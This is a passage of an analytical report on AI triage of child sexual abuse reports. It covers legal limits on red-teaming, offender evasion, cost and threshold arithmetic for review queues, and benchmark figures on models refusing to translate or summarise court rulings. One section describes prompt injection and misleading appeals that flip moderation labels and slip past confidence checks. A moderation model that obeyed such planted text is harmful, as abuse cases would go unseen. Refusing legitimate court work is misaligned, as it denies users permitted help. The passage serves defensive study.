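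Supporters of the proposal argue that offenders have no such restrictions, so companies may release models whose worst failures only offenders have looked for. There is a precedent in the Justice Department's 2022 policy against charging good-faith security researchers under the federal computer-crime law, which followed years in which fear of prosecution discouraged people from reporting flaws. After users of xAI's chatbot Grok made sexualised edits of photographs of women and children, Pfefferkorn (2026) returned to the proposal in *There's One Easy Solution to the A.I. Porn Problem* and wanted Congress to act quickly this time.

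One objection to legal protection for testers is that someone could claim to be one in order to make CSAM. Restricting protection to employees and contractors would deal with impostors, but not with an employee who abuses the job. The images could also leak, and some might resemble real children. Kale and colleagues favour secure testing by vetted institutions, but accept that it would need careful rules to prevent misuse, leaks and harm to the people exposed to the material.

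A safe harbour also faces a political objection. Pfefferkorn told Mithani there is a feeling in Congress that protecting testers means helping Big Tech, which many members would rather punish. Pixel Envy's *Adequate Red Teaming of A.I. Models Requires Better Policy* supports her argument but doubts that xAI wants a safer model. A safe harbour would remove one reason not to test but wouldn't give an unwilling company a reason to start, so it might have to be combined with a duty to test.

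The argument over a safe harbour depends largely on how well tests with harmless substitutes predict whether a model will produce illegal images. If they predict it well, companies can avoid creating such images and a safe harbour adds little. Otherwise, companies are releasing models with an important risk unmeasured. This is hard to settle because checking the substitutes' accuracy would require running the illegal test.

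No federal safe harbour for this testing appears to have become law. In April 2026, OpenAI was still asking federal policymakers for "clear protections for good-faith image-based red teaming", and it asked states to protect detection, reporting, evidence preservation and safety research. OpenAI would exclude negligent and reckless conduct from these protections. In July 2025, Senators Cornyn and Andy Kim introduced a related bill, the PROACTIV AI Data Act, to encourage developers to screen their training data for known CSAM. The bill would give legal protection to companies that comply in good faith, the Washington Examiner's *Senators introduce bipartisan bill to purge child sexual abuse* reports. However, the bill addresses data screening, and a company could screen its data thoroughly and still not know what its model can produce.

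Even Pfefferkorn's version would help first-line review only indirectly. It would let a company find out whether its generator makes CSAM, which is different from letting it collect images to train or test a triage system.

### When a provider is liable for what users make

*Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers* (Mojica-Hanke, Goger and colleagues, 2026) examines who could be guilty under German law if a user makes realistic CSAM with someone else's model. Two computer scientists wrote a basic scenario and varied its features, such as whether users download the model or reach it online. Two public prosecutors and two legal scholars assessed the scenarios separately, and the team then settled the differences. The findings are expert opinion on hypothetical cases, and a court might decide differently.

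The user is the main offender. A company cannot commit a crime under German criminal law, but the person legally responsible for it can be guilty of aiding one. Prosecutors must show intent, not just carelessness. Intent can include foreseeing the risk and accepting it, so much depends on what the provider knew and did.

Under German law, terms of use that forbid making CSAM don't shield the provider, and may even help prove that it foresaw the danger. State-of-the-art safeguards make a charge of aiding unlikely, while weak or missing ones suggest that the provider accepted the risk. The safeguards must be up to date when a user downloads the model or, if the provider hosts it, every time a user makes a request. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues therefore advise providers to host their models instead of releasing them. They also recommend red teaming, so a provider that operates in both Germany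 and the United States may increase its legal risk in Germany by not testing and in the United States by testing.

Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a provider is not liable for illegal content that it stores for users until it has actual knowledge of it, and then it must act without delay. A triage model could trigger that duty before anyone reviews the content, if a court treated the model's flag as knowledge. A provider with 50,000 flagged items that no one had opened would then be worse off than one that had flagged nothing. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues don't discuss triage, but their analysis gives providers a good reason not to let a model flag more than people can review.

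In the United States, the STOP CSAM Act would let victims sue companies that host abuse material. Senators Grassley and Durbin proposed adding it to the annual defence bill in June 2026, according to MLex's *US senators add online safety provisions to the defense authorization* (2026). Techdirt's *Another Look At The STOP CSAM Act* (2025) describes an earlier version that would also have required providers to state in a CyberTip whether AI made or altered the material, if that information was reasonably available. Knowingly leaving it out could have cost a provider $50,000 to $250,000. Such a rule might improve the labels that reach NCMEC, though a provider that never checked would have no such information to report.

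### How the limits shape research

Kale and colleagues argue that standard AI safety methods assume researchers can see the data, prompt the model and publish the test, and that researchers can do none of this in child safety work. Three of the paper's eight contributors work at Thorn, which builds detection tools and has a direct interest in better access, but the legal constraints are real regardless. The paper lists 15 open problems, mostly about image generators.

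The problem closest to first-line review is detecting harmful prompts and outputs without typical examples. Most organisations don't have offender data, so they write their own test prompts, which may not resemble what offenders write. There is also no public benchmark, so a company can truthfully report high accuracy on a private test that nobody else can repeat. A hotline choosing between two products has to trust the companies' reported results or run its own trial.

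The paper also considers the view that child safety needs only more consistent use of existing methods. This is at least partly right for text, where work can start with OpenAI's moderation model and a good written policy, without any illegal data. It is less convincing for images, because even a small test needs a body with legal authority to hold the images.

### Training where the material already is

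Researchers can send their training program to a hotline or police force, which runs it on its own computers and returns scores or a finished model without releasing any images. Gutfeter and colleagues worked this way at the Polish hotline. This is the most faithful method because the model learns from real material, which no substitute fully replaces.

Developers mainly lose the ability to look at their classifier's mistakes. If a classifier wrongly flags 300 images, its engineers would normally open them and notice that, say, half show a hospital. Here they have to ask hotline staff, who have other work. David Rust-Smith, an engineer at Thorn, told Mithani that this dependence slows development because his team has to wait for feedback from partners who can lawfully store and review CSAM. Kale and colleagues point out that police have the necessary authority but may lack the money or technical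 expertise.

The data are also only as varied as the host's caseload. A hotline's data come from public reports and a police force's from seizures, so a model trained at one may do worse at the other. Neither can send the other its files just to find the reason for the difference.

### Sharing fingerprints, embeddings or weights

A model cannot learn from a hash list what unfamiliar abuse looks like. An embedding preserves more of an image's content. It is a list of numbers, often several hundred, that an image model produces so that similar pictures get similar lists. A provider could compute embeddings of the CSAM it finds, delete the images when the law requires, and train a small classifier on the embeddings.

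A provider that deletes the images and keeps only their embeddings is tied to the model that made them, because it cannot compute new embeddings when a better model appears. Nobody can check a suspicious label by looking at the picture, either. Keeping embeddings also raises a legal question, since software can sometimes rebuild a rough version of an image from its embedding. An embedding that preserves more of the image is better for training, but it is also closer to being data "capable of conversion into a visual image".

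The third option is for a hotline to train one classifier and share its weights, the numbers that determine its answers, with many providers. Each provider could run the classifier on its own uploads, but would have to trust the hotline's labels and get a new version when the material changed. Weights can also retain traces of the training data, so the hotline would have to check for this before sharing them.

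### Separate detectors for children and sexual content

A developer can avoid training on CSAM by training one detector on lawful adult pornography and another on ordinary photographs of children, then flagging images that trigger both. Each detector can have an open test set, although the developer still has privacy duties when using photographs of children.

As with Gutfeter and colleagues' pair of models, the combination misses an image if either detector does. Misses may be frequent because neither detector was trained on the kind of image it has to classify. The children in the training photographs are mostly dressed and facing the camera, and the sexual images show adults. Innocent pictures, such as a parent's photograph of a toddler in the bath, can also trigger both detectors. Interpreting such a picture may require the caption and the account's history, which a language model could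 process but the detectors cannot.

### Proxy concepts and court judgments

Researchers who study image generators use harmless pairs of concepts instead. Kale and colleagues trained a model on blonde people without glasses and non-blonde people with glasses, and it could then produce blonde people with glasses. *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (Cretu, Kireev and colleagues, 2025) used glasses to stand in for nudity and found that models could still depict children wearing glasses after filters had removed about 94% of the images of children from the training data. This is evidence that filtering alone is a weak safeguard, but how closely results with glasses predict results with nudity is unknown. The experiments also don't show whether any detector would catch the generated images.

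For text, court judgments are a promising source because they are public, describe proven crimes, and usually have the names removed. Before releasing version 1.5 of Apertus, an open Swiss language model, its developers tested it using cases from the Swiss Federal Supreme Court. *Apertus v1.5 Technical Report* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes the test, which turns these cases into requests an abuser might make and checks how far the model complies. The developers tested both the normal model and a version with its refusals removed, to see what the model could do if someone removed its safeguards. The normal model refused more often than Apertus 1.0, and the version without refusals was no more compliant than similar models that anyone can already download.

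Like CAREBench, the test measures whether a model would help an abuser, not whether it would recognise abuse in a report.

Another benchmark from the same court, TF-RefusalBench, is closer to a first-line reviewer's work (Wuhrmann, Stein and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts*). The researchers collected more than 15,000 criminal rulings and kept 648 long paragraphs that contained at least one word from a list of obscene and violent terms. Three language models compared the paragraphs for severity, and the researchers kept the 100 most severe, 89 of which they classed as sexual or involving minors. They translated the paragraphs so that each existed in German, French, Italian and English. Most mainstream models refused to translate some of the passages, so the team used one with weak safeguards. They then wrote 13 requests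 for a summary or translation of each version, 5,200 in all. Only approved users can obtain the benchmark.

The benchmark found refusals that an English-only test would have missed or misjudged. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b refused 14.7% of the summaries, while Qwen3 refused none. Llama 3.3 refused 13.6% of translations into French but only 1.9% into German. Repeating the same request sometimes changed the outcome. In a smaller trial, a one-sentence system prompt identifying the user as a court roughly halved Llama's refusals. Removing the model's refusal behaviour eliminated them but made it much more willing to help with harmful requests. That may be tolerable on a locked-down police computer but not in a public chatbot.

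A provider could use the same method to check whether a triage model will process a disturbing report at all, in each language it receives. Judgments are much less suitable for measuring whether the model recognises abuse. Judges write formally, in the third person and knowing the outcome, whereas reports contain slang, have messages missing and may involve two people who are both lying about their age. The word list also favours explicit passages, so the set is likely to miss patient, polite grooming. And because almost every case ended in a conviction, the set has few innocent conversations for estimating false alarms.

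## How offenders adapt, and which defences help

Offenders change their behaviour when a provider starts to catch them, so a model that did well on last year's reports may do worse on this year's. In *Child Safety Necessitates New Approaches to AI Safety*, Kale, Portnoff and colleagues note that fixed benchmarks soon go out of date for this reason. Language models make some old evasions harder, but offenders can write text that misleads the model reviewing it.

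### Ways of avoiding a reviewer

The simplest adaptation is to replace the words that a filter catches. Many offenders also persuade the child to move to another service, often an encrypted one whose provider cannot read the messages. The first provider then sees only the opening of the conversation, which usually looks like ordinary small talk. Some alter files so that their hashes no longer match, or remove the watermarks that identify AI-generated images. Others spread their contacts over many accounts, so that no single account looks alarming and banning one does little to stop them.

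Offenders can also target the reviewer, either by writing text meant to mislead the model or by sending floods of false reports, which waste reviewers' time and may get an innocent person suspended. Nobody appears to have published figures on how often either happens in child-safety work.

### New slang and indirect language

Language models recognise new slang much better than word lists do, though they still miss a lot of it. Carpenter, Samori and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models can disambiguate opioid slang on social media*, took 160 posts, half of them about opioids, and replaced the drug slang with made-up terms. Four language models still found 59% of the opioid posts on average, and 98% of the posts they flagged were about opioids. The share found by one official word list fell from 95% to 10%. The models succeeded because the rest of each post still sounded like talk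 about drugs.

A model that catches only some uses of a new term is still useful, because a person who sees those posts can add the term to the policy. Kath and colleagues describe a detector that consults a reference collection of examples. Reviewers keep adding to the collection, so the detector can respond to new tactics without retraining.

Indirect language is harder for models to detect than slang. In *A Fuzzy Evaluation of Sentence Encoders on Grooming Risk Classification*, Bihani and Rayz (2025) trained three older, small models to sort four-message passages from grooming chats by level of risk. The models had an F1 of 0.83 to 0.90 on the lowest level, but only 0.26 to 0.49 on the middle level and 0.53 to 0.82 on the highest. They tended to underrate passages in which the offender was indirect or used coded words. A current language model would probably handle the coded words better,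 but a polite, indirect request contains no unusual words. A related study by Bihani and colleagues found that even passages with severe risk often contained no explicit language.

An offender who disguises messages too heavily may confuse the child as well as the reviewing model. Fillies, Robertson and Hancock (2026), in *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open*, made 700 altered versions of 20 false claims about COVID-19 and gave them to seven language models. As the disguise grew heavier, the models generally became worse at both recognising the misinformation and working out what the text meant. The study used models in place of human readers, so people may respond differently, and Fillies and colleagues point out that people with a shared background can understand heavier disguise. An offender and child who have talked for weeks have that background, which is a good reason to give the reviewing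 model their earlier messages.

### Text that works on the model

Unlike a word list, a language model can be led to clear abusive content by text that works as an instruction. Planting such text is called prompt injection. The example prompt in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) shows why this is possible. It joins the task, the user's content, and the account's name and profile text into a single input. The user wrote much of that input, and the model has no firm boundary between the provider's instructions and the material it is supposed to judge.

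Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence scores often separate but do not reliably block prompt-injection hijacks*, measured how often planted text changed the topic labels that models gave to news articles. A simple planted text changed the label in 23% to 65% of cases, depending on the model and the set of articles. A stronger one did so in 99% to 100% of cases on all three language models.

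Sending low-confidence answers to a person gave little protection, though it is a sensible way to handle genuine uncertainty. Yao and colleagues set the confidence threshold so that about 5% of ordinary articles would go to review. The check missed 36% to 73% of the labels that the simple text changed, and 95% to 100% of those that the stronger text changed.

Arguments about a decision can also mislead a model. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Whitewashing Hate, Smearing Harmless Content*, had models classify posts as hateful or normal, showed them a misleading comment from a supposed reviewer, and asked them to decide again. On one dataset, the most damaging comments cut GPT-5.1's accuracy from 84% to 63% and that of Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, from 76% to 22%. Most of the models were easier to push into calling a harmless post hateful than into calling a hateful post normal. In child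 safety, the misleading argument might come in a suspended user's appeal or a malicious report. A model persuaded by a malicious report could help get an innocent person investigated.

### The same gap on every service

If many providers use one model, an offender who finds a gap on one service can exploit it on all the others. Using models from different companies only partly solves this, because different models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on more than 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models shared more of their errors, so the problem may grow as models improve.

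In one small child-safety test, Montes Delijorge (*The Slang Gap*, 2026) gave three public chatbots a coded request that hinted at child exploitation, and all three treated it as a harmless question about games or cryptocurrency. The evidence is weak because it rests on a single prompt and comes from a company that sells this kind of testing.

### What tests on other harms leave unknown

Most of these results come from news, film reviews, hate speech, drug slang and health misinformation, because the law restricts child-safety data. The texts were also short and mostly in English. A grooming chat can contain thousands of messages, and nobody knows whether that length makes planted text less effective or easier to overlook.

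The studies measure what happens when every item contains an attack, but the damage in a real queue depends on how many offenders try one. Suppose a model catches 90% of real cases, and a planted text makes it miss a case it would otherwise catch 99% of the time. If 2% of offenders use the text, recall falls to about 88%, a drop a provider might not notice. If the text spreads and 30% use it, recall falls to about 63%.

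### Separating instructions from evidence

The best-supported defence against planted text is to mark clearly which part of the input is evidence and tell the model never to follow instructions in it. How well this works depends heavily on the details, as Yao and colleagues' results for the stronger planted text show.

| Defence | Labels changed |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| A brief warning | 99–100% |
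| Markers and explicit rules, placed after the question (one model) | 33% |
| Markers and explicit rules, in the system message | 1–3% |

The system message is the part of the input that developers use for standing instructions. Putting the rules there helped even more against text written by someone who knew them. On the one model where Yao and colleagues compared the two placements, such text changed 89% of labels when the rules came after the question and 4% when they were in the system message.

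With this defence, accuracy on ordinary articles changed by no more than one percentage point. The main drawback is the need for repeated testing, because a new model or a rewritten prompt may undo the protection without anyone noticing. For further protection, a provider can also set the urgency from extracted facts, such as ages and deadlines, instead of the raw chat. However, the model that extracts the facts can still be misled, and a list of facts leaves out the tone of the conversation.

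Protecting a model from misleading arguments is harder. Lu and colleagues tried adding a comment that supported the model's original decision. On one dataset, this raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 22% to 54%, but largely because the model called almost everything hateful. It got fewer than 8% of the harmless posts right. In a triage queue, keeping the model's first judgment on file and sending appeals to a person would be safer than asking the model to reconsider.

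### Account behaviour

An offender can rewrite every message but still has to contact children. Providers can see whether an account approaches many young strangers, how many of them block it, and whether it has details in common with an account they have already banned. Ordinary software can count these things and pass the result directly to the routing rules, so text in the chat cannot change it. Some of these signals remain available when messages are encrypted, because a provider may still know who contacted whom.

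Tech Coalition's *Tech industry more than doubles child safety improvements in 2025* reports that member companies made more use of behavioural detection that year, but this doesn't show how well the tools work. A case at the payments company Block illustrates their limits. After a tip from Meta, Block found 18 accounts linked to suspected sales or purchases of CSAM. According to Tech Coalition's *Lantern transparency report 2025*, the payments would have been difficult to connect to child exploitation without Meta's information.

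Examining an account's behaviour reduces privacy and can cause false alarms, because a football coach, a youth worker or a popular streamer also hears from many children. A new account has no history to examine, so behaviour is better used to raise a report's priority than to lower it. A report with an alarming chat should stay high priority even if the account has otherwise been quiet.

### Different models side by side

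Voting among models helps only to the extent that they make different mistakes. A standard formula estimates that a group of *N* models is worth *N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*) independent opinions, where *ρ* is the average correlation between their errors. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.68 for copies of the same model on forecasting questions, so ten copies were worth only about 1.4 independent forecasters.

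Combining models from different companies may add little protection, because they tend to make similar errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) tested GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors, which would make the three equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters. The overlap is probably smaller for grooming reports, since a surprising event makes every forecaster wrong at once, while the right answer about a grooming chat can usually be found in its text.

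The results for planted text are more directly relevant. Yao and colleagues found that when the stronger planted text misled one language model, a second language model gave the same wrong label 99% to 100% of the time. Jev 1.14, a model built only to choose between fixed options, gave that label 10% to 12% of the time. Adding Jev 1.14 as a check cut the share of changed labels that escaped review to about 12% for two of the language models.

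A provider would therefore gain more from pairing a language model with a different kind of classifier than from buying a second language model. Even so, an attacker who could query Jev 1.14 repeatedly found a text that changed 78% of its labels, so a provider should not let outsiders test the second model freely. Disagreements also take up reviewers' time. With the third language model, the two systems gave different labels to 6% of ordinary articles, which already exceeded the 5% review budget.

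### Sharing information between providers

When an offender moves a child to another service, each provider sees only part of the conversation. Lantern, a programme run by the industry group Tech Coalition, lets companies share signals such as account details, web addresses, hashes and keywords. It had 31 member companies at the end of 2025, including three financial institutions. In one case, signals from the streaming service Twitch led Meta to a man who appeared to be exploiting several boys and to be head coach at a children's football academy in Britain. He also appeared to pose as a teenage girl on Instagram. British police arrested him.

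Companies shared 983,602 signals in 2025, but 96% were web addresses and hashes, which mostly help to find files. Only 2,375 concerned grooming and 1,215 concerned sextortion. Though few, these signals may be valuable because nearly all contained account information, and the payment companies said the signals revealed sextortion payments they would otherwise have missed. A language model could help by finding usernames for other services in a reported chat and drafting a signal for a person to check.

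Lantern's overall effect is hard to judge. Members acted against 31,504 accounts in 2025 after receiving signals, down from about 100,000 in 2024 according to Tech Coalition, even though the number of active companies nearly doubled. Companies report these results voluntarily, and they shared less account information than in 2024. Some signals were out of date by the time another company looked at them.

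Sharing is also slow and carries risks for users. Most members still use Lantern through a web page instead of an automatic connection. A person must review a signal before sharing it, and the company that receives it must investigate for itself before acting. These checks matter because a mistaken signal could lead to someone losing accounts at several companies, including a payment service. If the suspected offender is a child, the signal goes only to the company directly concerned. BSR, the consultancy that assessed the programme's effects on human rights, warns that details of how it works may also inform offenders, which limits how open the programme can be.

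### Unannounced testing

A provider needs tests that neither the model nor the team running it has seen. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten models that screen requests to chatbots. The model with the best overall score was 91.0% accurate on prompts from public benchmarks and 33.8% accurate on new ones. Young suggests that the training data included the public prompts. A supplier could therefore truthfully quote a high benchmark score for a product that fails against new tactics.

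Testers can reword past reports, add planted text and send the results through the live system without warning, for example as seeded test cases with known correct answers. Kath and colleagues recommend continuous testing and suggest that language models can help write the attacks. Testing takes skilled staff and some of the reviewers' time, and the provider has to make sure no invented report reaches NCMEC or the police.

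### Raising the priority of suspected manipulation

If a report seems to contain text written to mislead the model, a person should see it sooner, because otherwise an offender loses nothing by trying. A separate check has to look for such text before or alongside the main review, since the model can't be relied on to notice that it has been misled.

A model's low confidence can help to order these reports, though it is a poor way to block attacks. Yao and colleagues found that a randomly chosen changed label had lower confidence than a randomly chosen ordinary one 92% to 93% of the time across a range of planted texts. With the stronger planted text, this difference disappeared on film reviews for two of the three language models. No one appears to have published a trial of ordering reports this way.

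A check for text meant to manipulate the model adds work for human reviewers whenever it flags an innocent report. Teenagers paste jokes about chatbots, and a victim may forward a message that the offender designed to confuse moderators. If a provider receives 100,000 reports a day and the check wrongly flags 0.5% of them, people have 500 extra reports to read. At five minutes each, that is about 42 hours of work a day. A flag should count only as a reason to look at the report, because it doesn't show that anyone has abused a child.

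If reports containing suspicious text go to the urgent queue, someone could fill it by adding such text to thousands of junk reports. Suspected manipulation needs a separate queue that limits how many places one reporter or group of linked accounts can take up, and reviewers should check a random sample of the excess. The fixed rules about deadlines and self-harm should still override the limit. Grouping reports by the reported account, as Coop does, makes 500 complaints about one person count as one. The limit will sometimes affect genuine reporters, because a class of pupils all reporting the man who is blackmailing their friend can look like a coordinated attack.

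## Choosing the threshold: the arithmetic of missed cases and false alarms

A model can rank reports by how urgent they look, but someone has to choose the threshold below which reports are closed unread. Raising it means more real cases are missed, and lowering it gives reviewers more innocent reports to read. This tradeoff depends heavily on how rare real cases are.

### Precision when urgent reports are rare

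Suppose a million reports arrive and 2,500 of them are urgent, close to the share that NCMEC escalated in 2025. A model with 95% recall and 98% specificity flags 95% of the urgent reports and wrongly flags 2% of the others.

The model finds 2,375 urgent reports and misses 125. It also flags 2% of the 997,500 other reports, which makes 19,950 false alarms. Reviewers therefore receive 22,325 reports, and only about 11% of them are urgent. The general formula needs only three inputs:

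precision = (recall × base rate) / (recall × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate))

The table changes one input at a time.

| Change | Found | Missed | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,375 | 125 | 19,950 | 11% |
| Recall 80% | 2,000 | 500 | 19,950 | 9% |
| Recall 99% | 2,475 | 25 | 19,950 | 11% |
| Specificity 90% | 2,375 | 125 | 99,750 | 2% |
| Specificity 99.9% | 2,375 | 125 | 998 | 70% |
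| Base rate 0.1% | 950 | 50 | 19,980 | 5% |
| Base rate 1% | 9,500 | 500 | 19,800 | 32% |

Recall hardly affects precision here, so a provider that watches only precision could miss four times as many urgent reports and barely notice. Specificity affects precision far more, because almost all of the million reports are non-urgent and so subject to the false-alarm rate.

A precision of 11% is a large improvement on reading reports in random order, where one in 400 is urgent. A reviewer would have to read 950,000 reports in random order to expect to find 95% of the urgent ones. The model saves less reading when real cases are common. *Learning to Triage Vulnerability Reports from Program Analysis* (2025) used a language model to rank 119 reports of possible software flaws, 67 of them exploitable. Analysts following its ranking would find 90% of the exploitable ones after 74 inspections, compared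 with an expected 107 in random order.

### An unknown base rate

The figure of 2,500 is a guess, because NCMEC can count only the urgent reports that someone noticed. If it overlooked as many as it found, the base rate would be 0.5%. The same model would then find 4,750 urgent reports and miss 250, twice as many as before. Its precision would still rise to 19%, so it would look better on the provider's dashboard. The true number could also be lower than 2,500, because some escalated reports may turn out not to be urgent.

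Providers can narrow the uncertainty by having people read samples of the closed queue, a method that a later section covers.

### The cost rule

Let C_FA be the cost of a false alarm and C_M the cost of a missed case. If a report has probability *p* of being urgent, closing it costs *p* × C_M on average and escalating it costs (1 − *p*) × C_FA. Escalating is therefore cheaper when

*p* > C_FA / (C_FA + C_M)

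Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derives a general version of this rule. He notes that costs need not be monetary and could be wasted time or the severity of an illness. The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two costs. If a missed case costs 200 times as much as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/201, or about 0.5%.

Elkan also warns against measuring costs from different baselines. A well-known bank-loan dataset assigned a cost to refusing a good customer but none to refusing a bad one, although the bank's cash position is the same in both cases. The same mistake is possible in triage, because a reviewer spends five minutes on a report whether or not it is urgent. Counting that time in both cases makes the threshold C_FA / C_M. At a cost ratio of 200 to 1, this raises the threshold only from 0.498% to 0.5%, but at 2 to 1 it raises it from 33% to 50%.

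To see the rule choose between settings, suppose the provider can run the same model in three ways on the million reports.

| Setting | Missed | False alarms | Review time at 5 minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict (recall 80%, specificity 99.5%) | 500 | 4,988 | 582 hours |
| Middle (recall 95%, specificity 98%) | 125 | 19,950 | 1,860 hours |
| Loose (recall 99%, specificity 90%) | 25 | 99,750 | 8,519 hours |

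Moving from strict to middle adds about 15,300 reports, of which 375 (2.4%) are urgent. That is well above the 0.5% threshold, so the extra reading is worthwhile. Moving from middle to loose adds 79,900 reports, but only 100 of them (about 0.13%) are urgent, which is too few to justify reading them. The threshold applies only to the reports added at each step, and the average precision of the whole pile can be much higher.

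The harm from an error can also differ from report to report. In Elkan's example, a bank loses more by approving a large fraudulent card payment than a small one. Similarly, missing a threat with a deadline tonight does more harm than missing a meme. If missing that threat does 2,000 times as much harm as a false alarm, the threshold for that report falls to 0.05%.

Thresholds this low require the model to estimate small probabilities accurately. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) warns that a fixed cost threshold cannot guarantee error rates if the model's probabilities are poorly calibrated. A threshold of 0.5% only works if the model can tell a report with a 0.3% chance of being urgent from one with a 0.8% chance. This is hard to check because, even if the scores are accurate, a sample of a thousand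 reports scored at 0.5% could easily contain two or nine urgent ones instead of the expected five.

The unknown base rate is a problem here too. If the true base rate is 0.5% and the provider calibrated its model for 0.25%, a report scored at 0.4% has a 0.8% chance of being urgent. The model would close the report, but the cost rule would escalate it if the score were correct. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) applies the same cost rule to alerts about possible cyberattacks and, as a precaution, also escalates alerts just under the threshold if the model is very uncertain about them.

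### When reviewers are scarce

The cost rule assumes that every false alarm costs the same, which is roughly true while reviewers have time to spare. But suppose the team can read only 12,000 of the 22,325 reports that the middle setting escalates. The other 10,325 wait, and if they are typical of the reports between the strict and middle settings, about 250 of them are urgent. Counting those as escalated raises measured recall even though nobody has read them.

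Delays also grow long before a team reaches its limit. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, model a team that checks AI output and use a standard formula for the average wait before a task reaches a person:

wait = ρ / (1 − ρ) × (1 + *c*²) / 2 × average review time

Here ρ is the share of the team's time the work takes up, and *c*² measures how uneven the review times are. Take one reviewer who averages five minutes a report, with *c*² equal to 1. If the work fills 90% of her time, a report waits 45 minutes on average. If the number of reports grows by a tenth, the work fills 99% of her time and the average wait is more than eight hours. If a few chats take an hour to read and raise *c*² to 3, both waits double.

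Bartolucci and Vivo conclude that it is rational for busy reviewers to check only riskier items, so scrutiny falls when it would matter most. They also find that AI relieves an overloaded team only if checking its output, plus the later work its mistakes create, takes less time than doing the job by hand. In triage, that later work would include handling a second report from a victim who writes again because the model closed her first.

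A better fixed threshold won't solve this, because the right threshold changes with the length of the queue. Ranking the reports works better than using a threshold to decide which ones to read, because the team then always reads the most valuable ones first and stops when its time runs out.

### A small queue worked by hand

Reports are best ranked by the expected harm averted per minute of review. In this invented example, four reports are waiting for one reviewer in order of arrival. The units of harm are arbitrary, so only the relative amounts matter.

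| Report | Chance it is real | Harm per minute of delay, if real | Expected harm per minute | Minutes to review | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Widely shared meme | 90% | 0.1 | 0.09 | 3 | 0.03 |
| Long chat, possibly grooming | 40% | 6 | 2.4 | 20 | 0.12 |
| Hint of a meeting | 20% | 10 | 2 | 5 | 0.40 |
| Blackmail threat | 50% | 10 | 5 | 10 | 0.50 |

A report's priority is its expected harm per minute divided by the minutes needed to review it. The harm in each case continues until the reviewer finishes the report. Working from highest priority to lowest, she finishes the blackmail threat at minute 10 (50 units of harm), the hint of a meeting at minute 15 (30 units), the long chat at minute 35 (84 units) and the meme at minute 38 (about 3 units). The total is 167 units, and any other order gives a higher total.

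| Order | Total expected harm |
|---|---|
| Arrival | 301 |
| Chance of being real | 220 |
| Expected harm per minute | 195 |
| Expected harm averted per minute of review | 167 |

If a false alarm that takes ten minutes to review goes to the front of the queue, every other report waits ten minutes longer, which adds about 95 units of harm, more than half the original total. If nothing else were waiting, the same false alarm would take only ten minutes of the reviewer's time. The harm depends on what else is in the queue, so no single value of C_FA is right for a busy team.

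*Design and Scheduling of an AI-based Queueing System* (Lee, Namkoong and Zeng, 2024) studies this kind of ranking for content moderation when a model's labels are sometimes wrong. Suppose each minute of delay carries a penalty of 25 for an urgent report and 1 for any other. If only 11% of the reports labelled "urgent" really are, the average penalty for delaying one of them is about 3.6 per minute. Ranking them all as if the penalty were 25 would push too many other reports behind them. In the paper's simulation with real online comments, correcting for such errors removed about 30% of the extra penalty that came from not knowing which comments were really toxic.

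Lee and colleagues also let the penalty for delay grow faster as an item ages, so that old, low-ranked items eventually reach the front. This would be a useful safeguard for vague reports, but it works less well when a blackmailer has set a deadline, because much of the harm may happen at the deadline and hurrying afterwards averts less of it. The fixed rules about deadlines are therefore still necessary. The method also assumes that reports arrive at a steady rate, so a coordinated flood could disrupt it, and the estimated error rates may come mainly from items that people chose to review.

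Ranking also moves some urgent cases down the queue. *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices* (Mastrianni, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) models radiology departments where software moves brain scans with signs of a particular condition to the front. Patients with that condition waited less, but patients with other urgent conditions could wait substantially longer. A provider that buys a good sextortion detector and has nothing comparable for grooming could likewise make grooming victims wait longer. It should therefore measure waiting times for each type of offence, including those the detector does not look for.

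### Reading a report, closing an account, telling the police

A provider often uses a single score for every decision. But reading a report unnecessarily wastes five minutes, while wrongly closing an account may cause someone to lose years of messages and photographs, so the cost rule gives each decision its own threshold. The costs below are invented and measured in five-minute reviews.

| Decision | Cost of wrongly doing it | Cost of wrongly not doing it | Threshold |
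|---|---|---|---|
| Show the report to a person | 1 | 200 | 0.5% |
| Report the user to the police | 40 | 200 | 17% |
| Close the account | 100 | 50 | 67% |

The police threshold is lower than the one for closing an account because officers examine a report before they act, whereas a closure takes effect at once. Failing to close an account also does less harm, because the provider can restrict it while it waits. These judgements are debatable. Someone who puts the harm of wrongful police suspicion at 1,000 units would set the police threshold at 83%, and the wrongful accusations described in the next section give some reason to take that view.

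The provider sets the threshold for reporting to police, but other people bear most of the consequences of its mistakes. If it weighed only the consequences to itself, it would report nearly everything. In the United States, the duty to report also limits its choice, even where weighing missed cases against false alarms would give a different threshold.

Closing an account without human review requires a much higher threshold, because a person could review the report in five minutes instead. *Fragility-aware Classification for Risk Characterization and Robust Learning* (2025) derives two thresholds. Below the lower one the system dismisses the case, above the upper one it acts automatically, and in between a person decides. With the losses assumed here, automatic closure beats review only if (1 − *p*) × 100 is less than 1, so *p* must be above 99%. The system would dismiss reports below 0.5%,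 and people would review everything in between. This middle band shrinks as the loss assigned to a review rises, and disappears at about 67 units. The calculation assumes that reviewers make no mistakes, so it overstates the value of review.

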